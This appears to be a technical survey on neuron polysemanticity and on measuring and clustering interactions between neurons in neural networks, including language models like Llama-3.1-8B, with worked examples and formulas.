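In an ideal tie, the shared network responds with ½ at the correct output and about 0.05 at each of the others. The squares sum to ½, half of it from the active feature and half from the 99 small leaks. Raise the same errors to the fourth power and the leaks almost vanish, leaving a total of 0.063. The network can then turn all its outputs up by a factor of 1.64. The correct response rises to 0.82, each leak rises to 0.08, and the total falls to 0.0056. The same calculation for other exponents gives:

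| Exponent | Naive solution | Ideal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.0056 |

The trained network's response to a single active feature was 0.81 of the correct value, very close to the 0.82 calculated here. Its loss was about 28 times lower than the naive solution's, whereas the calculation gives about 90 times lower. Real leaks are less even than the calculation assumes, and the calculation leaves out inputs with several active features. Those inputs may also break the tie under $L^2$, since a positive and a negative feature can partly cancel on a shared neuron, which never happens in the naive solution.

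The exponent matters this much only because the readout is linear. The absolute-value network also trained on squared error, but it shared neurons. Its outputs pass through a second ReLU with a bias, which can set small leaks to zero, so the limit on rank does not apply. Language models train on cross-entropy instead, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Neither experiment shows whether that loss favours sharing.

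### How the fifty neurons divide the work

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that each feature excites a cluster of five to seven neurons, which they call its codeword. Each neuron belongs to ten to twelve clusters. The input weights fall into two groups, about 0.34 from a feature to the neurons in its cluster and about −0.02 to all the others. The readout mostly inverts these weights.

Researchers tested whether the clusters identify the features by taking the activations that one feature produces in its own cluster and placing them on the neurons of another feature's cluster. In every pair of equal-sized clusters, the second feature's output was the largest. The set of active neurons therefore determines which feature's output is largest, regardless of the neurons' exact activations.

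They could also replace the trained weights with three numbers: one weight inside the clusters, one outside, and a scale for the readout. With the trained network's own clusters, the loss was 1.13 times that of the original network. With clusters they designed themselves, each with five neurons and as little overlap as possible, it was 1.12 times. When they drew the clusters without reducing the overlaps, it was 1.7 to 2.0 times. The overlaps therefore have to be small, but it hardly matters which features share a neuron.

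This layout is close to the one in the pairwise-AND construction of Hänni and colleagues, where random clusters overlap a little, but here it emerged from training alone. The task is also simpler than pairwise AND, because each function depends on only one input. Some details remain unexplained. The weights within each cluster vary, and the network performs somewhat worse when they are made uniform. Neurons in more clusters tend to have lower weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation.

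Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network ten times as large, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, and its errors were again spread fairly evenly. They did not check it for clusters. Gibson (2026) independently found similar codes in one-layer networks that had to identify which inputs were active, so the result doesn't depend on this one task.

### Reading clusters from the weights

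In the July network, the clusters were visible in a plot of the weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) had already turned this kind of inspection into a method in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. The method uses only the weights and biases, so it does not require running the network on any input or training a second network to interpret the first. It mostly ignores the size of each weight and records only whether it is positive, negative or zero.

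The method rests on a hypothesis called feature channel coding. The hypothesis is that trained networks compute each feature as Adler and Shavit's hand-designed network does, on a set of neurons that all receive the feature's inputs. This set is the feature's code. The question was whether training would produce such codes.

In a minimal example, five neurons compute $x_1 \wedge x_2$ (the AND of two inputs) and $x_3 \wedge x_4$. Every positive weight is 1 and every bias is −1.

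| Neuron | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | + | + | + | + |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | + | + |

The columns for $x_1$ and $x_2$ have their plus signs in the same places, which shows that neurons 1, 2 and 3 are the code for $x_1 \wedge x_2$. The other two columns show that neurons 3, 4 and 5 are the code for $x_3 \wedge x_4$. The negative bias means that one active input is not enough to activate a neuron, so these are ANDs rather than ORs. Neuron 3 belongs to both codes, so it responds to any two of the four inputs and seems to have no clear function when viewed alone. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ are active, it produces a false reading of ⅓ for each AND because it is one of three neurons in each code.

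The trained networks mostly had a single hidden layer and learned to evaluate logical formulas. Adler and colleagues extracted the complete codes, and the computations the codes carry out, both for formulas that join several ANDs with ORs, such as $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)$, and for a one-dimensional version of a vision task. They also found the coding in networks trained on formulas with negated inputs and on formulas made only of ORs.

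Surprisingly, the same kind of code also appeared in networks that had to learn formulas of the opposite form, such as $(a \vee b) \wedge (c \vee d)$. This formula is false exactly when $a$ and $b$ are both absent or $c$ and $d$ are both absent. That condition is an OR of ANDs, and the code appeared because the networks used the condition to learn the formula.

Trained weights are less regular than the table, and some columns will match by chance. Adler and colleagues therefore counted the matching patterns and found far more than chance would produce. The patterns emerged gradually during training. As the formulas grew longer, accuracy broke down when the network could no longer fit enough codes, and it had no other method.

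These results show that training can produce overlapping clusters that perform logical operations. However, the researchers wrote the formulas themselves, so they knew what a correct decoding would look like. For deeper networks, where each layer receives features that are already encoded, they propose decoding one layer at a time. They describe their results so far as preliminary and somewhat limited.

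### Polysemantic neurons in language models

The best-known early evidence from language models comes from a 2023 study of sparse probing by Gurnee and colleagues. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a feature of the text from a network's activations. The researchers limited each probe to a few neurons and varied how many it could use. If a probe can tell French from other languages using a single neuron, the model may have a neuron for French, whereas if the probe needs many neurons, the model has spread the feature across them. They tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

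Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to one property of the context, such as the language of the text. But in the early layers, recognising a fixed two-word phrase took a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. Sharing would be most useful in these layers, because a language has far more such phrases than an early layer has neurons.

Successful probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, as the argument about random layers showed. The claim of superposition also depended on the assumption that the phrases were unrelated, which seemed safe at the time but is now the main point in dispute.

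*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's 2026 essay, gives further examples of the offshoots that he thinks researchers mistook for unrelated meanings. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Without that history, its inputs look arbitrary. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of encoded text and to some Bengali. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata decoded the strings, translated the Bengali, and found words with "pr" in both.

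He attributes much of the remaining confusion to poor tools and poor architectures. When he first studied the image model InceptionV1, almost no neuron in its last layer made sense. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. If that holds up, the disorder in that layer came from the network's design rather than from an unavoidable shortage of neurons.

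In his audit of Qwen3-32B, which he calls preliminary, he classed about another 7% of neuron poles as having two related jobs and left 2–4% unexplained. A pole appears to mean one sign of a neuron's activation. If so, a neuron could have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, and both poles could count as clean.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) judge a neuron by its role in the computation as well as by its inputs. They examine the small circuits that include the neuron and group them into "modes". Some neurons have one mode, some have mostly one, and some have several. For example, a Colorado neuron has a rare mode for tornadoes. Shilov and colleagues report that the work used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and that its short descriptions could predict and simulate strong activations.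 Weak activations may still contribute to other computations, unless the model can do without them.

### One job or several

The strongest support for the Goodfire view comes from another group's study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons write to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

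This is low compared with the small network trained under $L^4$ loss, where each active neuron writes to the outputs of about eleven unrelated features. The readout there works only because the other neurons in the right cluster reinforce the correct output. If Llama relied on the same scheme, most of its active neurons would add several unrelated concepts at a time. The finding is evidence against that scheme in Llama, at least for contributions large enough to show up in a neuron's output.

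One neuron in layer 28 adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention "John". The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but it has a single effect on the output. Two unrelated acts of recall both need that effect, so they still share the neuron. Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons tend to represent related concepts.

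Evidence that a neuron has several jobs usually comes from the inputs that activate it. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that generates explanations of neurons, split the text that activates neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B into short segments and compared their meanings. The segments formed several well-separated groups, which the paper presents as evidence that the neuron has several meanings. But distinct groups of inputs are expected whether the neuron has one job or several. The same procedure would also separate cats from cars, or English words with "pr" from Bengali ones.

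A neuron's examples may also share a pattern that people do not recognise. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Its examples would look like a random assortment to a researcher who had not studied thermodynamics. This is a good reason not to call a neuron polysemantic too quickly. But if any assortment might have a hidden theme, failing to find one proves nothing, and an ingenious observer can probably find a theme in most lists, so finding one proves little either.

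Neel Nanda thinks several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. Hindustan Times reports that he also has a second objection, which is that even if every neuron had one meaning, those meanings might not reveal what the neurons do in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

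### Telling the two readings apart

A single-pattern explanation of a neuron has to predict the neuron's responses to inputs that nobody used to devise the explanation. The V-shape explanation of the cat-and-car neuron does this well. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should also respond to pointed things that are neither cats nor cars, and it does respond to such things as the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It should not respond to animals whose faces have the wrong shape, and it does not respond to a dobermann. An explanation that only listed cats and cars would have predicted none of this. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

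The explanation should also predict better than one produced the same way for a random direction, because random directions can look coherent too. Tigges and colleagues include such a baseline.

Retraining the network from different random weights would test more directly why two features share a neuron. If a neuron combines cats and cars because they share a shape, other networks trained on the same images should tend to combine them too. If the two share a neuron only because they rarely appear together, many other pairings would have worked as well, and a new network would probably choose a different one. The $L^4$ network fits the second explanation, because clusters that the researchers designed, with different combinations of features sharing neurons, did about as well as its own. But its features were designed to be unrelated, so it had no common patterns to find. Language has many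 such patterns, so the result from this small network does not carry over directly to networks trained on language.

Shilov and colleagues cite research that found families of neurons common to independently trained GPT-2 models. To help settle this dispute, researchers would have to check whether neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things respond to the same combinations in each model.

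## Measuring how neurons interact

A search for clusters usually begins by scoring how closely each pair of neurons belongs together. Some scores compare what activates the two neurons, some compare how the neurons affect the output, and some estimate how much one neuron feeds into the other. Of the pairwise scores described here, only the ablation score directly measures interaction in the strict sense, which is the difference between two neurons' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects.

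### Activations that vary together

The simplest score is the covariance of two neurons' activations. Over $K$ inputs, with $\bar a_i$ the average activation of neuron $i$, its absolute value is

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(a_i(x_k)-\bar a_i\big)\big(a_j(x_k)-\bar a_j\big)\right| .$$

A high absolute covariance means that two neurons' activations rise and fall together, or that one reliably rises when the other falls. A few highly variable neurons can dominate these scores, so researchers often divide by both neurons' standard deviations, which gives the absolute correlation, between 0 and 1. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 on 100 of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. Their absolute correlation is 1 if they are active on the same 100 inputs, but only about 0.01 if they are never active together.

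Measuring covariance takes little compute because the network runs only once on each input and the rest is multiplication. However, one layer of Llama-3.1-8B already has 103 million pairs of neurons.

Covariance can mislead because it doesn't measure how neurons affect the output. Two neurons that are both active at the start of every sentence have high covariance, even if one promotes capitalised words and the other suppresses commas. Covariance can also be close to zero for neurons that have the same effect, for example if one promotes "John" in texts about password cracking and another promotes it in texts about the Gospels.

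Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call covariance an upstream measure, because it depends on how inputs drive the neurons. They compared it with downstream measures, which depend on how the neurons affect the output. One of these, output sensitivity, multiplies the two neurons' gradients on each output and adds up the products, so it is high when both neurons push the same outputs. Another uses the Hessian of the loss $L$, the table of its second derivatives:

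$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}\right| .$$

A high value means the effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the activation of the other. For each input, computing the full table for a layer takes roughly one extra backward pass per neuron, or 14,336 passes for a layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

The Hessian can be high even when two neurons contribute to the output independently. Suppose the output is $a_i + a_j$ and the loss is half the squared error. The second derivative of the loss with respect to $a_i$ and $a_j$ is then 1 because the loss is curved, although neither neuron changes what the other adds to the output. In the ReLU networks that Lange and colleagues studied, the curvature of the loss was almost the only source of the Hessian, because the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its second derivative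 is zero except where the pieces meet. Their Hessian therefore measured much the same thing as output sensitivity. Positive and negative values on different inputs can also cancel, because the formula sums over inputs before taking the absolute value.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They grouped the neurons of each hidden layer by several upstream and downstream measures, which they had expected to agree. The upstream measures largely agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groups had little in common. The same split appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it slightly. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the measures rather than from what the networks learned.

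High covariance can mean that neurons are doing nearly the same thing. Some of their networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. These networks had more sharply defined groups, mainly because neurons in the same group had become near-copies of each other. Losing a neuron does less harm when the network has a copy of it.

A measure can also penalise copies. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, multiply the correlation $\rho$ of two neurons' activations by a factor that is small when their output weights $v_i$ and $v_j$ point in similar or opposite directions:

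$$\big(1 - |\cos(v_i, v_j)|\big)\,\rho(a_i, a_j).$$

The idea is that neurons that are active together but write in different directions may complement each other. Two exact copies score zero. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so for most pairs the factor is nearly 1 and the score is close to the correlation.

### Removing one neuron, the other and both

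Pairwise ablation measures interaction directly. Let $\ell$ be some output of the network, $\ell_{-i}$ the same output without neuron $i$, and $\ell_{-ij}$ the output without either neuron. The interaction, averaged over inputs, is

$$\psi(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell - \ell_{-i} - \ell_{-j} + \ell_{-ij}\big].$$

The following cases are for a single input on which both neurons are active. In the additive case, each neuron adds 1 to the output.

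| How the output uses the neurons | $\ell$ | $\ell_{-i}$ | $\ell_{-j}$ | $\ell_{-ij}$ | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR: either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A positive value means that the neurons need each other, which Chowdhury and colleagues call synergy. A negative value means that one can stand in for the other, or redundancy. They use these labels in their appendix, but they explain the positive sign the wrong way round. They write that it means removing both neurons harms the output more than the two single removals do in total. The harm from removing both is $\ell - \ell_{-ij}$, and subtracting the two single harms gives

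$$(\ell - \ell_{-ij}) - (\ell - \ell_{-i}) - (\ell - \ell_{-j}) = -\big(\ell - \ell_{-i} - \ell_{-j} + \ell_{-ij}\big),$$

which averages to $-\psi$. A positive $\psi$ therefore means that removing both does less harm than the single removals added together. In the AND case each single removal costs 1, for a total of 2, but removing both also costs only 1, because the first removal has already destroyed the output. In the OR case the single removals cost nothing and the joint removal costs 1.

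The paper's main text defines the score for forming clusters as the same expression with a minus sign in front, and again labels positive values as synergy. As written, that score would favour redundant pairs. But the clusters that Chowdhury and colleagues formed with it had a positive average $\psi$, so the minus sign may be a misprint.

Another problem is where they read the output. They take $\ell$ immediately after the layer that contains the neurons, as a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream. Each neuron adds its own term to that stream, so removing neuron $i$ lowers $\ell$ by the same amount whether or not neuron $j$ is present, and $\psi$ is exactly zero for every pair in the layer. The values they report are not zero, so their code presumably computes something else, perhaps with a normalising step before the readout. Until that is clear, their measurements are hard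 to interpret. Two neurons in the same layer can interact only through later nonlinear steps, so $\ell$ has to be read after those steps.

Cost is the main obstacle to using $\psi$ at scale. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B would need 103 million joint ablations for every input. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore approximate the interaction with a second derivative. Apart from their extra minus sign, the approximation is

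$$\psi(i,j) \approx \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}\;\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j].$$

This approximation works if the second derivative stays roughly constant as the activations fall to zero. It fails completely for the AND neuron $\text{ReLU}(a_i + a_j - 1)$. When both activations are 1, the neuron is on a straight part of its curve, so the second derivative is zero, but $\psi$ is 1. The SiLU in Llama is smooth, so the failure would be less extreme, but a large ablation can still cross a bend that the local derivative does not reflect.

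Even an exact $\psi$ depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to a logit, which is the number that the model converts into a probability. Measured on the logit, $\psi$ is zero. Measured on the probability of one of two possible tokens, $\psi$ depends on where the logit starts. If it starts at 0, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with one neuron and 0.98 with both, and $\psi$ is −0.28. If it starts at −4, the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.12 with one neuron and 0.50 with both, and $\psi$ is +0.28. The neurons appear redundant in the first case and synergistic in the second only because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

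$\psi$ can also miss redundancy among more than two neurons. If any one of three neurons is enough for the output, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so $\psi$ is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 for every pair, even though any of the three can substitute for the others.

### Importance on the same inputs

Co-attribution avoids joint ablations by counting how often two neurons are important on the same input. Shilov and colleagues scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by activation times gradient at the last token of each prompt and treated the top five in each layer as important. For each pair, they counted the prompts on which both neurons were important.

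The raw count favours neurons that are important on many prompts, since these coincide often by chance. Suppose neuron $i$ is important on $n_i$ of $N$ inputs, neuron $j$ on $n_j$, and both on $n_{ij}$. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of coincidences $E$ and its variance $V$ would be

$$E = \frac{n_i n_j}{N}, \qquad V = E\;\frac{(N-n_i)(N-n_j)}{N(N-1)} .$$

The z-score, $(n_{ij} - E)/\sqrt{V}$, gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Here are two pairs of neurons, each tested on 10,000 inputs:

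| | Rarely important | Often important |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which each is important | 100 and 200 | 3,000 and 3,000 |
| Expected coincidences | 2 | 900 |
| Observed coincidences | 20 | 950 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 21 |
| z-score | 12.9 | 2.4 |

The first pair coincides ten times as often as chance predicts, and the second only 6% more often, even though the second pair coincides far more often in the raw counts.

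Shilov and colleagues kept pairs with at least five coincidences and a z-score of at least 8. The minimum count is needed because the z-score is unreliable for very rare neurons. If two neurons are each important on 10 of ten million prompts, a single coincidence gives a z-score of about 316.

The z-score also measures how certain an association is, not how strong. If the second pair in the table kept the same proportions over ten million inputs, its z-score would rise from 2.4 to 75 and pass the threshold. The pair would still coincide only 6% more often than expected by chance. With that much data, the ratio of observed to expected coincidences is a useful second check.

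Counting coincidences takes as little compute as attribution, because five neurons in each of 30 layers form only 11,175 pairs per prompt. The full model has 105 billion possible pairs, but most never occur.

However, two neurons can be important together without interacting. One neuron might promote plural nouns and another might promote football vocabulary, and both would raise the probability of "goals" after "scored two". If the training text contains many match reports, the two will be important together far more often than expected by chance, even though each has the same effect on the prediction with or without the other. The attribution scores also use absolute values, so a neuron that supports the prediction and one that opposes it count as important together.

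Shilov and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters by forming clusters from a million prompts with eight scores. They measured the share of prompts on which at least one of the first 10,000 clusters passed their ablation tests. The share was 9.94% for activation times gradient, 6.31% for the gradient alone and 2.72% for activation alone. When they shuffled neurons between the clusters from the best score, it was 2.91%. Activation alone therefore did no better than shuffling, which is good evidence that a search for working clusters needs information about the output.

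### Links from one neuron to another

The measures so far are symmetric, so they cannot show that one neuron feeds another. For that, Arora and colleagues compute an edge weight from a source neuron $s$ to a target neuron $t$ in a later layer:

$$\text{RelP}_{s \to t}(x) = a_s(x)\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} .$$

A large value means the source supplies much of the target's activation on this input. The derivative comes from a simplified copy of the original network, in which every nonlinear step acts as a fixed multiplication. The method is called RelP, for relevance patching.

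RelP takes each fixed multiplier from a run of the original network on the same input. In the normalising step, it holds the vector's divisor constant. In attention, it holds constant the weights that determine how much each position contributes. In the SiLU, which is $z$ times the gate factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$, it holds the gate factor constant. This changes the derivatives but leaves the activations as they were.

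A gated neuron also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and RelP halves the derivative through each of them. Suppose $g_t \cdot x$ is 2 and $u_t \cdot x$ is 3. The gate factor is 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3, or about 5.3. With ordinary derivatives, input times gradient gives 6.5 for the first quantity and 5.3 for the second, which add up to more than twice the activation. RelP gives each of them 2.64, which adds up to the activation. Because this holds at every step, each layer's contributions add up to the same total.

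To compare edges across the network, Arora and colleagues convert each weight into a flow:

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{RelP}_{s \to t}(x)}{a_t(x)}\;\text{RelP}_t(x),$$

where $\text{RelP}_t$ is the target's own attribution to the output, computed through the same simplified copy. If the source supplies 1 of the target's activation of 4, and the target contributes 0.6 to the output, the flow is 0.15.

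One neuron can affect another directly through the residual stream or indirectly through neurons in the layers between them. Blocking derivatives through the intermediate MLPs gives the direct effect, while allowing them gives the total effect. Arora and colleagues compared the two on sentences in which Llama-3.1-8B had to choose a singular or plural verb. They kept only the strongest edges and replaced the activations of neurons outside the circuit with averages. When they ranked edges by direct effect, about 100,000 edges preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Ranking by total effect did worse, perhaps because total effects count the same route several times.

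In the same comparison, RelP also did better than integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient at several points between a baseline activation and the real one. RelP needed one backward pass to score the neurons, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Edges take more computation because each target neuron requires its own derivatives. Arora and colleagues therefore computed edges only among the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution on each example.

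*RelP* (2025) provides independent support for the simplified derivatives. It tested how well they and ordinary gradients estimate the effect of swapping in activations from another prompt, using eight language models. The simplified derivatives came closer to the measured effects, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of MLPs. These tests were on larger components, and Arora and colleagues were the first to apply the method to single neurons and the edges between them.

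RelP can badly underestimate the effect of one neuron suppressing another. Suppose the target's gate input would be 2, but the source lowers it by 8, to −6, and the target's other factor is 1. The source changes the target's activation from 1.76 to about −0.01. But the fixed gate factor is 0.0025, so the edge weight is only about −0.01, too small to pass any reasonable threshold. RelP also holds attention weights constant, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing them, such as directing a later attention step to the subject of the sentence.

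### Groups of three or more

Three or more neurons can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent. Suppose two neurons are each active on a random half of the inputs, independently of each other, and a third is active when exactly one of the first two is. The activity of any two determines the third, but each pair is independent and so has zero covariance. A graph built from covariances would therefore not connect them. This is the simplest case of parity, which is whether the number of active neurons is odd or even. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their pairwise method would miss such groups.

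Averaged pairwise ablation also fails to detect parity. Suppose the output is 1 if an odd number of three neurons are active, and each neuron is active at random and independently. The interaction of the first two is nonzero only when both are active. It is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2 if the third is active and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 if the third is inactive, so the average is zero. The same kind of alternating sum over all eight ways of keeping or removing three neurons is +4 when all three are active and zero otherwise. This sum detects the dependence, but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 490 billion groups of three to test.

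The O-information, which *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) introduced, summarises the dependence in a group of any size $n$:

$$\Omega(X) = (n-2)\,H(X) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, the average number of bits of information in a set of variables, and $X_{-j}$ is the group without member $j$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. For two variables it is always zero. For three on-or-off neurons, the calculation is short:

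| Three neurons | $H(X)$ | $H(X_j)$ | $H(X_{-j})$ | $\Omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one another | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Parity | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Independent | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

*Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) points out that an O-information near zero is ambiguous, because redundancy and synergy can cancel. Suppose each of three neurons has four possible activations and so carries two bits. One bit is the same in all three neurons, and the remaining bits follow the parity rule. The shared bit contributes +1 and the parity bits contribute −1, so the O-information is 0, the same as for independent neurons, even though these neurons depend on each other.

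Estimating the entropies is also difficult. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have about a million possible patterns, and real activations are continuous. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that such estimates need either a model of the whole distribution or simplifying assumptions, usually that the variables are Gaussian.

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, made the Gaussian assumption. They trained 20 networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, on handwritten digits and computed the O-information of groups of neurons together with the correct label. Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. When they retrained only the most synergistic neurons from fresh weights, accuracy fell less than when they retrained randomly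 chosen neurons or neurons chosen one at a time.

This suggests that the measure picks out useful groups, at least in very small networks, but the method could not have detected parity. It rescales each variable to a bell curve and then uses a Gaussian estimate, which depends only on the correlations between pairs. In the parity example these are all zero, so the estimate would be zero instead of −1. The search could also miss such a dependence, because Clauw and colleagues tried every group of six and then enlarged the best group one neuron at a time. A dependence that appears only when all seven members are present would not show up in any group of six.

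### What the measures give for two redundant neurons

Two neurons in the same layer carry the same information if both have an activation of 1 on the same half of the inputs and 0 on the other half. Whether they interact depends on how the output uses them. If the output is 1 whenever at least one of them is active, they are backups. If the output is the sum of their activations, they are copies whose contributions add up, and losing either halves the output. The table gives the Hessian and $\psi$ for inputs on which both are active, with half the squared error as the loss.

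| Measure | Backups | Copies that add up |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of activations | 1 | 1 |
| Loss Hessian | 0 | 1 |
| Pairwise ablation, $\psi$ | −1 | 0 |
| Co-attribution over 10,000 inputs | Neither is ever important | z = 100 |
| RelP edge between them | None | None |
| O-information, including the output | +1 | +1 |

Correlation and O-information do not distinguish backups from copies whose effects add up. Pairwise ablation does, but a search for pairs with high $\psi$ would group neither the backups nor the copies. RelP gives no edge between neurons in the same layer at the same position because they cannot feed each other, although both may feed the same later neuron.

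Co-attribution misses exact backups because a small change to either neuron leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. Trained networks may seldom have backups this exact. Removing any one neuron from the six-neuron cluster for "an" in Llama-3.1-8B has almost no effect, but Shilov and colleagues still found the cluster by co-attribution. So its neurons must have had large enough gradients to rank among the top five in their layers on many of the same prompts.

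## Grouping neurons into clusters, with and without overlap

A table of pairwise scores can be treated as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each pair's score is the weight of the edge between them. Clustering means looking for groups of neurons with heavy edges within each group and light edges between groups. Most algorithms that researchers have used on neurons return a partition, in which groups cannot overlap.

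### Clusters in the weights

An early approach took the edges straight from the network's weights, without running it on any input. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, joined neurons in neighbouring layers by edges as heavy as the absolute weight between them. They judged a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by its normalised cut,

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)},$$

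where $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the edge weights of all its neurons. Each term is the share of the group's connections that lead outside. Completely separate groups give 0, and twelve equal groups chosen at random give about 11.

Finding the division with the lowest cut is infeasible for all but tiny networks, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. It gives each neuron $k$ coordinates, taken from eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, so that strongly connected neurons lie close together. It then groups nearby neurons into clusters.

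With twelve groups, networks trained with dropout usually had a lower cut than copies whose weights the researchers had shuffled within each layer, as did six large image-recognition models. But the groups were far from separate. An earlier paper from the same team, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Shared neurons may be one reason, since a neuron with strong connections to two groups adds to the cut whichever group it is assigned to.

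A large weight also has little effect if the neuron it comes from is rarely active, which is a good reason to score pairs on real inputs instead.

### The Constant Potts Model

Lange and colleagues clustered their similarity tables by maximising modularity. This score compares the edge weight inside each cluster with the weight expected by chance, given how strongly each neuron is connected overall. The comparison depends on the whole graph, so the number of groups elsewhere can affect whether two groups are merged. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov, 2011) illustrates this with a ring of small groups, each fully connected inside and joined to the next by a single edge. If each group has five nodes, modularity keeps neighbouring groups apart when the ring has fewer than 22 groups and merges them when it has more.

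Their alternative, the Constant Potts Model, replaces the chance comparison with a fixed price $\gamma$ for every pair of neurons in the same cluster:

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_c \left[ e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2} \right].$$

$e_c$ is the total weight of the edges inside cluster $c$, and $n_c$ is its number of neurons. A pair of neurons in the same cluster raises the score only if the edge between them weighs more than $\gamma$, and a pair with no edge lowers it. Merging two neighbouring groups of five in the ring adds one edge and 25 pairs, so it raises the score only when $\gamma$ is below 1/25, however long the ring is. In the best partition, the average weight over the pairs in a cluster is at least $\gamma$, and the average over the pairs between any two clusters is at most $\gamma$.

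The five neurons from the first section show how this affects a shared neuron. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 carry out one computation, and neurons 3, 4 and 5 carry out another. If each pair that works together has an edge of weight 1 and the other pairs have no edge, the graph is two triangles that share neuron 3, with six of the ten possible edges.

| Partition | Score | $\gamma = 0.2$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1.2$ |
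|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | $6 - 10\gamma$ | 4.0 | 1.0 | −6.0 |
| One triangle and one pair | $4 - 4\gamma$ | 3.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Two pairs, with neuron 3 alone | $2 - 2\gamma$ | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| All separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $\gamma$ is below 1/3, all the neurons merge into one cluster. Between 1/3 and 1, neuron 3 has to join one triangle, which leaves the other two neurons as a pair. Either choice of triangle gives an equally good partition, and the result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the neurons. Above 1, each neuron is its own cluster. No value of $\gamma$ therefore returns both triangles.

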